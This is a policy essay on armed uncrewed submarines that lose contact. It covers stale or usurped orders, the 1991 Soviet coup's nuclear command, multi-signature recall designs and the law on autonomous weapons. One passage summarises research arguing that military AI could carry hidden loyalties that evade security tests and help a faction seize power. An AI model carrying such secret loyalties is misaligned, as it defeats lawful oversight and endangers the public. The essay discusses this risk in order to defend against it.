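An old order can be more legitimate than a new one if the people who sent the new one had no right to. If a small group overthrows a government and seizes its navy's headquarters and codes, vessels in contact with headquarters will receive new orders from the usurpers, while any vessel out of contact will keep following the last orders it received from the overthrown government.

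An order is fresh if no later one has replaced it, and legitimate if the person who gave it was entitled to give it. A serial number can show that an order is newer than the last one, and a digital signature can show that its sender held the right key, but neither can show how the sender got the key.

Suppose that on day 12, instead of a ceasefire, State A's defence minister locks up the president and takes over the naval transmitter. On day 20 the submarine comes up and receives a correctly signed and numbered order to attack the ships of a neutral country that has condemned the coup. If its software obeys the newest order, the submarine will attack them. With daily contact, it could have received that order a week earlier.

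Infrequent contact protects a fleet from this less than it seems to. The table is based on the assumptions that a coup lasts three days, its leaders send orders at once, the lawful government cancels those orders as soon as it returns to power, and vessels obey the newest order.

| Contact interval | Vessels that receive the plotters' orders | How long each of them keeps the orders | Average across the fleet |
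|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 3 days | 3 days |
| 10 days | 30% | 10 days | 3 days |
| 30 days | 10% | 30 days | 3 days |

The average stays the same because a longer interval delays the cancellation as much as the order. With a ten-day interval, most of the fleet never receives the plotters' orders, but three vessels in ten carry them for at least a week after the coup has collapsed. Dated consent would cut the time these vessels hold the orders from ten days to two if the software fixed the two-day limit regardless of who signed them.

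A president who has lost an election could exploit the same gap in the last week in office by sending out submarines with months of orders and no way to receive a recall. The orders would be lawful when the president gave them, but the successor would have the authority to cancel them and no way to do so. Eisenhower's standing nuclear orders also outlasted his presidency, but Kennedy could have cancelled them.

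### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Foros, Crimea. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have loosened the Soviet Union.

Three men each had a "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons: Gorbachev, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates what the officers in charge of Gorbachev's briefcase told prosecutors. At 4.32 p.m. the officers' equipment signalled that every link had failed. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that this was as it should be and would last 24 hours.

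The head of the relief shift arrived the next morning unaware of what had happened, because he and his men were staying at a resort without radio or television. A border guard gave them a transistor radio, and they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to continue as president. They knew he was healthy, since he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight. They still obeyed the order to leave, and that evening both shifts flew to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory had been erased.

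Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, include a reconstruction by the arms-control specialist Nikolai Sokov, who puts Gorbachev's loss of control at about 73 hours. Accounts of who could have launched nuclear weapons during that time conflict:

- Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the unit responsible for the president's briefcase, testified that losing the president's terminal disabled the whole command system.
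- Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the defence industry, said the General Staff could still have retaliated without the president.
- Moiseyev said he had changed the codes, which made all three briefcases useless and left him in complete control, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*.
- Sokov concludes that the other two briefcases gained full powers once Gorbachev's had gone silent, so that Yazov or Moiseyev could have ordered a launch if the warning system registered an attack.

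Boldyrev and Maslyukov may both be right if Boldyrev meant a launch that began with the president. The accounts reasonably support the view that the General Staff could have retaliated, but it is much less certain that the plotters could have struck first. *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist, told the US Senate that September that a first strike needed the approval of the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff. With Gorbachev cut off, the plotters had at most two of the three approvals.

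They may not have had even two. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev as a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected an article that had said so, because nobody had established that he supported it. Gorbachev said Moiseyev had not supported the coup.

The vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had declared himself acting president. He would have been the lawful successor if Gorbachev really had been too ill to govern. Tsypkin found no evidence that anyone gave Yanayev a briefcase.

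### Alerts and submarines

Yazov told his commanders about the new regime at 6 a.m. on 19 August and ordered the armed forces to a higher state of readiness. The head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, confirmed this six months later in testimony printed in the *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996).

The evidence that the alert extended to nuclear weapons is weaker. Sokov relies partly on a blog post by a former navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk. He remembered crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft, which he could not recall happening before, and standing ready for an hour. Igor Kudrin, a submarine commander, said twenty years later that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines had gone on alert. They were in port but could fire from the pier.

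At least one service chief apparently moved in the other direction. The blog Vukutu reproduces a Chicago Tribune report that General Yuri Maksimov, head of the land-based missile force, ordered his mobile missiles back to their bases. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on Soviet nuclear command, interpreted this as defiance of the plotters. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different forces.

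Less is known about the submarines at sea. American intelligence reportedly picked up only routine messages to those on patrol. Sources disagree about whether their crews could have launched missiles on their own. Pavlov told the Senate that every long-range Soviet weapon, including those at sea, had an electronic lock that needed a code from the leadership. Bruno Tertrais writes in the Sokolski and Tertrais collection that Soviet captains could technically launch without outside input until the early 1990s. Blair, in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, cites a later CIA warning that some crews might have this ability. If Tertrais is right, a captain could have acted alone whether or not he believed the radio announcements.

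*The Forgotten Mutiny* (Pasko, 2008) reports that one crew did leave port without permission, sailing the submarine B-855 from its Pacific base on the night of 20 August. The B-855 was a diesel attack submarine with no long-range missiles, but its departure shows that a crew free to disobey a usurper is also free to take its vessel out of everyone's control.

### What the commanders would have obeyed

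Blair told the same Senate hearing that the heads of the navy, air force and missile force had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on individual commanders.

Their agreement is plausible, but nobody tested it, because the plotters are not known to have ordered a launch. After the coup failed, every general also had good reason to say he had opposed it. Sokov adds that the agreement did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, which belonged to the ground forces under Varennikov. If the Khabarovsk story is true, an alert order reached aircrews even though their commander, Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup.

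Commanders on land had more chance to show how they would respond to orders. More than 350 tanks reinforced the Moscow garrison, but the general in charge of Leningrad refused to send troops into that city. According to a study hosted by RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network, Shaposhnikov and the head of the airborne forces privately promised Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president leading the resistance, that they would defy an order to storm the parliament building. Colonel V. S. Smirnov, whom the study also quotes, said that commands had passed down "without a hitch" and that the army would have obeyed any order.

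Shaposhnikov's testimony partly supports Smirnov. He said that practically everyone had complied with the readiness order, and that he did not blame them, because it didn't tell them to use weapons against civilians. But the ministry removed 30 senior officers for their conduct during the coup, and he said many of them had gone further than the order required.

The generals had practical motives as well as constitutional ones. According to The Moscow Times (2011), they refused to use force because they had no faith in the plotters and expected to be blamed for any bloodshed. The plotters would not put their orders in writing. A more competent group might have met less resistance. Senator Sam Nunn discussed control of the weapons with Gorbachev on 2 September and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

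### The check that machines remove

A usurper normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to them. Developers could also give military systems secret loyalties that security tests miss and that take effect after deployment. The report recommends rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties and several independent suppliers for critical systems.

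An armed uncrewed submarine can pose the first of these problems without advanced AI. A simple program that checks a signature and a serial number will carry out orders from whoever holds the key. It cannot detect that the official story is false, as the briefcase officers did.

Blair describes equipment that let the Soviet General Staff fire land-based missiles by remote control, bypassing both the crews and their commanders. A crew willing to refuse the order could not have stopped such a launch.

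The briefcase officers are also the best evidence against relying on people. They knew that Gorbachev was healthy and still handed over his terminal. Tsypkin attributes this to decades of fear of the KGB. A program has no such fear, and its designers could in principle make it refuse every time.

Human refusal can also depend on one person. In April 1961, rebellious French generals in Algeria approached General Thiry about a nuclear device awaiting a test in the Sahara. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan write in the Sokolski and Tertrais collection that he actively considered their request before deciding not to join them. He made the right choice, but the device's safety should not have depended on it.

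In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government serve their users only within the law and refuse to commit illegal acts even when ordered to. This works best when the act itself is clearly illegal. An order to torpedo a ferry full of protesters is unlawful whoever signs it, so the software could refuse without deciding who is president.

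Having the software reject unlawful orders works much less well for ordinary military orders. An order to sink a State B warship might be lawful if it came from the president and unlawful if it came from a minister who had imprisoned the president, even if the two messages were identical. To tell them apart, the software would have to decide who governs the country. On 19 August 1991, the first day of the Soviet coup attempt, it would have had to decide whether Gorbachev was ill, as state radio reported.

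A machine that chose which claimant to obey would hold political power. If a navy's submarines recognised one claimant over another, they could help settle the contest, and so could the programmers who had written the test for legitimacy months earlier. A submerged vessel would have to decide from a few hundred bits of radio message, with no way to question a witness, whereas a court can hear both sides and have its mistakes corrected on appeal.

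### Three ways to handle a disputed order

| Design | In an ordinary handover | In a coup | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the newest order | The new leader takes control at the next contact. | The plotters take control at the next contact. | Whoever holds the keys and a transmitter |
| Obey only the original order | The new leader cannot change anything. | The plotters cannot redirect the weapon, but the lawful government cannot recall it. | Whoever was in power when the weapon left |
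| Stop attacking when authority is in dispute | The new leader takes control unless someone contests the handover. | Neither side can use the weapon to attack. | A foreign enemy, and anyone able to start a dispute |

Obeying the newest order is the best rule in a stable country, where lawful changes of leader and policy are far more common than coups. Obeying only the original order is the worst of the three rules for a long mission. It blocks a usurper's orders, but it also blocks every lawful recall, and it rewards a leader who sends weapons out just before losing office.

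The third design limits the harm from a coup, but only if someone tells the vessel that a dispute exists, and plotters who control headquarters won't. One solution is to give signing keys to several institutions and require more signatures to order an attack than to suspend attacks. In State A, for example, the president, the speaker of parliament, the chief justice, the defence minister and the head of the navy could each hold a key. An attack order would need three signatures, and any two keyholders could suspend attacks. The law would specify in advance whose signatures were valid, and the software would only count them.

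The choice of keyholders matters more than their number. After the coup, Shaposhnikov required two signatures on military orders, his own and the chief of the General Staff's. In August 1991 the same rule would have relied on Yazov and Moiseyev, who then held those posts. Sokov reports a later proposal to move the General Staff's briefcase to the prime minister, but the prime minister of 1991 was one of the plotters. The speaker of the Soviet parliament took part in the plotters' discussions but refused to join their committee, so a rule that required his signature might have stopped them. Keyholders also need their own access to a transmitter, or plotters can block the suspension.

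Two keyholders could abuse their power by disarming a fleet during an invasion, or an enemy could steal their keys. Suspension also gives a political advantage to whichever side needs the navy less. The Soviet plotters were relying on tanks in Moscow, so idle submarines would hardly have hindered them. For a conventionally armed vessel, these risks are usually smaller than the risk of letting one faction order attacks. But a country that expects a sudden invasion could reasonably require three signatures to suspend its vessels.

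A dispute over control can also outlast the mission. The coup was over in three days, but Sokov estimates that uncertainty over who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal lasted at least six months after the country broke up that December. An uncrewed submarine would run out of energy long before six months had passed, so the keyholders would also need a way to tell it which port to return to, or to disable its weapons permanently.

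## What do current law and policy require of weapons out of contact?

No treaty limits how long an armed vessel may be out of contact, and neither do the published policies of the United States, Britain, China or Russia. The law does require commanders to call off attacks that would wrongly harm civilians, and governments to keep their ceasefires. Both duties fall on people, who may be unable to send new orders to a submerged weapon for days.

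### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

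The clause on cancelling attacks does not name the people it binds. Lawyers usually apply it to commanders and to whoever carries out the attack, because a pilot over a target may see something the planners missed. An uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to make that check, and software cannot hold a legal duty, so the duty stays with people on land.

A submarine out of contact can miss the notice that an enemy vessel has become a hospital ship. Under the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, a state must give its enemy a military hospital ship's name and description ten days before using it. Suppose State B converts an old warship, sends the notice on day 11 and puts the ship into service on day 21. If State A's submarine listens every ten days, it can learn of the change on day 20. If it listened only every 30 days, it would still have the ship on its target list on day 21. White paint and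 red crosses are little help to a submarine that recognises ships by their engine noise. Ten days is therefore about the longest the submarine can go between contacts and still receive such a notice in time, provided headquarters passes it on at once.

If nobody can reach the weapon, a lenient reading is that the duty to cancel an attack ends, as it does with a missile that can't be recalled, because the law does not demand the impossible. A stricter reading is that the silence is a planning choice, so the duty to take feasible precautions already covers it. The stricter reading is more convincing for a patrol of several weeks, because a commander who plans a long silence can foresee that something will change during it. But lawyers consider military needs when they decide what is feasible, so a navy could cite stealth to defend ten days of silence, and perhaps more.

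The legal assessment also depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole patrol is a single attack, the president and planners made their assessment on day 0 for every ship the submarine might meet in a month. If each torpedo launch is a separate attack, nobody assessed the launch on day 16. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits a launch better than a month of waiting.

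Even on the strict reading, Article 57 would not have protected State B's frigate, because it covers civilians and specially protected targets, and a warship remains a military target during a ceasefire. The article's detailed rules also mainly concern attacks that affect civilians on land. For fighting at sea, it requires "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses. The United States never ratified the Protocol, though it accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions.

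### When a ceasefire binds forces that have not heard

The older law of armistices fits the frigate better. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare, governments must officially notify the responsible authorities and the troops of an armistice in good time. Fighting stops immediately after notification or on a date that the parties fix. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863, separated the responsibility of the two sides from that of their officers more clearly. An armistice bound the two sides from the agreed day, but officers were responsible for breaking it only from the day they received official word.

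State A and State B agreed that their ceasefire would take effect at once, so it bound State A from day 12. If they had left out a date, State A might argue that its submarine could go on attacking until someone notified it. That argument would be weak because the submarine carries no troops to notify, and the people who control it, at headquarters, knew about the ceasefire on day 12.

The attack on day 16 therefore breaks the ceasefire, whatever the software had received. State A's best defence would be force majeure, the rule that excuses a state when an event beyond its control makes compliance impossible. But the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as a statement of the law, rule out this defence when the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation. State A chose the ten-day interval. Unless the ceasefire included grace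 periods like those in the Treaty of Ghent, State A would owe compensation for the ship and its crew.

State B may also have a right to renounce the armistice. The Hague Regulations allow this after a serious violation and, in urgent cases, let the injured party resume fighting immediately. State A would have to persuade State B quickly that the attack was a mistake.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the president approved an attack on a lawful target during a war. The person most at risk is an officer who learns of the ceasefire on day 12, has some way to reach the submarine early or to warn State B's ships, and does nothing. Even then, a military court might more easily convict that officer of neglecting a duty than of a war crime. NATO's principles for military AI, as quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, require "clear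 human responsibility". A navy could meet that standard by naming one officer who must recall each vessel when policy changes.

### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

American policy comes closest to addressing the problem, in a passage of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on the time, place and purpose of an attack.

| Subject | Wording | What it leaves open on a 30-day patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weapons must complete engagements "within a timeframe" that fits the intentions below. | There is no maximum, and the glossary does not define "engagement". |
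| Area | The same sentence requires a "geographic area". | There is no maximum size. |
| Intent | Both limits must be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". | The intentions could be those of day 0 or of the day of the attack. |
| Lost communications | "Communications degradation" and "jamming" appear in a list of causes of failure. | There is no rule on whether an autonomous weapon should continue or stop. |

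A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get "additional operator input". On day 16 the submarine is still within its assigned area and 30-day limit, so it does not have to do either. If an engagement means only the minutes between choosing a target and hitting it, the time limit barely affects the length of the patrol.

Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the original 2012 directive, explains the change in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The old text limited only time, and the new one adds geography, so the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in both. This guards against a machine that roams the oceans indefinitely, but a weapon operating for a month in a marked area would still meet the requirement.

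A Pentagon lawyer could still find support for regular contact elsewhere in the directive. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against objects that commanders "did not intend to be the targets". If this refers to their intentions on day 16, sinking the frigate is an unintended engagement, which the directive is meant to prevent. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for an ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. But State A's submarine behaves as its designers intended, so a reviewer who looked only for malfunctions would miss the danger.

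US policy on weapons that lose communications has become less explicit. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to choose their own targets "in the event of degraded or lost communications". The 2023 version omits that sentence. Some of the protection survives, because a weapon designed to switch to choosing its own targets would now need senior review as an autonomous weapon. The old rule never covered weapons that were autonomous from the start.

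If State A's submarine were American, it would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need. Scharre notes that the 2012 text required the senior officials to request a waiver together, whereas any one of them can now request it. The directive exempts mines, so a vehicle that lays ordinary mines at preset positions might avoid the senior review, even though the mines would be harder to recall than a submarine.

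Outsiders cannot see how reviewers handle long periods without contact. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had disclosed little about which weapons had been reviewed.

### Is the directive about to change?

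The 2023 directive was overdue for replacement by late 2026. Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security noted that the update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text is publicly known.

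The memorandum calls for the update to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That could help with stale orders if the Pentagon takes it to mean the chain of command at the moment of attack. It would not help if it means the chain of command at launch, because the submarine already complies with that.

The memorandum also aims to remove barriers to rapid deployment. In a June letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an incident, and that adversaries might provoke one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*,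 2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

### Britain, China and Russia

British defence policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and a wider Ministry of Defence policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", as The Cove reports. The ministry has said that this involvement can mean live supervision or setting a weapon's operating limits in advance, so preloaded intent can count as human control. Britain could approve a 30-day patrol under this policy, but officials could also decide that the context requires more frequent contact.

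In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed a rule that sounds stricter. It would ban weapons that combine five traits: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover State A's submarine, which can receive a recall every ten days and attacks only warships. But the submarine would not count as acceptable either, because China described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. China has left itself room to decide how to treat weapons that fall between the two categories.

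Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Its papers for the talks list possible methods, including the ability to intervene and limits on a weapon's operating time and area. Russia could apply those limits to its own submarines without accepting that anyone else may set them.

### The Red Cross limits and the UN talks

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. The rules would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, situation of use, duration, area and scale, so that a human can exercise judgment over a specific attack. They would also require effective supervision and timely intervention.

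State A's submarine meets several of these conditions. Its targets are warships, and a closed patrol area in wartime may have few civilians in it. The ICRC has not specified a maximum duration, but a commander who approves a month of attacks on unknown ships has hardly judged any specific attack. A vessel that nobody can reach for ten days also fails the condition of timely intervention. Of the proposals considered here, the ICRC's gives the frigate the best protection.

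The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of an autonomous weapon's operation. The phrase "when necessary" lets each state decide when limits are needed. In 2026 the members had to decide whether to turn such language into law.

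Delegates met in Geneva for a review conference on 16–20 November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. By Thursday, every operative part had alternative wording. At about 2.00 on Saturday morning, delegates saw a draft that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and both were gone by 3.30.

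The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold supports a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his account Russia made the last-minute objections, and the United States had helped weaken the text earlier. Because the members decide by consensus, any of them, including Russia and the United States, can block a maximum contact interval there.

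### The same patrol under each rule

The table applies these rules to State A's submarine and its attack on day 16. It applies each national policy as if the submarine belonged to the country with that policy.

| Rule | Could the patrol go ahead? | Would the rule protect the frigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, with feasible precautions for civilians | No, because a warship is still a military target |
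| Armistice law | Yes, because the war is still on at departure | In law, from day 12, but no recall arrives until day 20 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after two senior reviews or a waiver | Only if reviewers judge intent at the time of attack |
| British policy | Probably, if preset limits count as enough human involvement | Not reliably |
| Chinese position | Not banned, but not clearly acceptable | Only if China insists on suspension at any time |
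| Russian position | Yes, if Russia approves its own controls | No |
| ICRC proposal | Probably not with ten-day silences | Yes, if timely intervention is mandatory |
| CCW decision of November 2026 | Yes, because it contains no limits yet | No |

Hague Convention VIII adds nothing to the table, since the submarine is not a contact mine.

### When the controlling ship is lost

The published rules only partly answer the question Alix Valenti asked in Shephard about uncrewed vessels after the enemy has sunk their controlling ship.

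Suppose a destroyer controls an uncrewed escort armed with defensive missiles, and a torpedo sinks the destroyer. The government and its aims are unchanged, so the escort's orders are not stale in the sense used here. The fleet commander can give control to another ship only if that ship has the right equipment and codes. The escort also cannot tell from silence alone whether the destroyer has sunk, lost an antenna or been jammed. If it switches to a new controller too readily, an enemy might pose as one.

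Under Directive 3000.09, some weapons that defend uncrewed vessels do not need senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. Scharre points out that the Pentagon could therefore put a supervised version of Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. If the destroyer carrying the operator sinks, that supervision ends, and the directive has no express instruction for this case. The safest reading is that the weapon must stop firing until another operator takes over, since a mode that fires without supervision would have needed its own review.

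The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew under military discipline. Some lawyers accept that both can control the vessel remotely. On that view, the torpedo may have killed the escort's commander and crew even though it did not hit the escort, which would put the escort's status as a warship in doubt. A navy could avoid this dispute by naming successors, in order, before departure and loading their keys on board.

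### Should a treaty set a maximum contact interval?

The case for a binding number is that governments can interpret words like "appropriate" and "timely" to allow whatever they already wanted to do. A ten-day limit would be easy to understand and would match the notice period for hospital ships. At the rate of policy change in the Iran war, cutting the interval from 30 days to ten would reduce the chance of missing a change from 63% to 28%. The limit would also help governments end wars, because ten days after a ceasefire, captains would know that any vessel complying with the treaty had either had a chance to receive the news or lost its permission to attack.

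That last condition is essential, because a rule that only required a vessel to listen would not protect against a broken receiver. It also answers part of the stealth objection. A submarine that needed to hide could stay silent for a month, as long as it didn't attack after day ten. To remain able to attack throughout a 30-day patrol, it would need only two contacts at sea.

Opponents reasonably reply that a treaty would publish the limit, so an enemy could block the broadcasts until the limit expired. A state could set shorter, secret limits for its own vessels, but it could not exceed the public limit in an emergency. A single limit would also suit some wars badly. A 28% chance of missing a change is still high, and governments might treat ten days as officially safe even when their own circumstances required a limit of two days.

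Verification is the greater difficulty because the contact interval is set in software. An inspector could confirm in dock that a vehicle does not fire after its clock passes day ten, but the owner could load different software that night. Outsiders cannot observe whether a submarine is listening to a broadcast at sea, and no navy will publish its broadcast schedule. A government that suspected others of cheating would have little reason to accept the military disadvantage of complying.

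Hardware is easier to check because inspectors can see whether an armed vehicle has the radio receiver and antenna it needs to receive a recall by radio. A treaty could require that equipment on every armed XLUUV, along with a tamper-resistant log for investigators to examine after an incident. The log would help only if the vehicle survived and its owner handed it over. Such a treaty would still let a navy choose a bad interval, but it would prevent the worst design, a mobile weapon that nobody can call back. Governments could adopt the expiry rule in their own policies without waiting for the CCW, and announce it when they sign a ceasefire.
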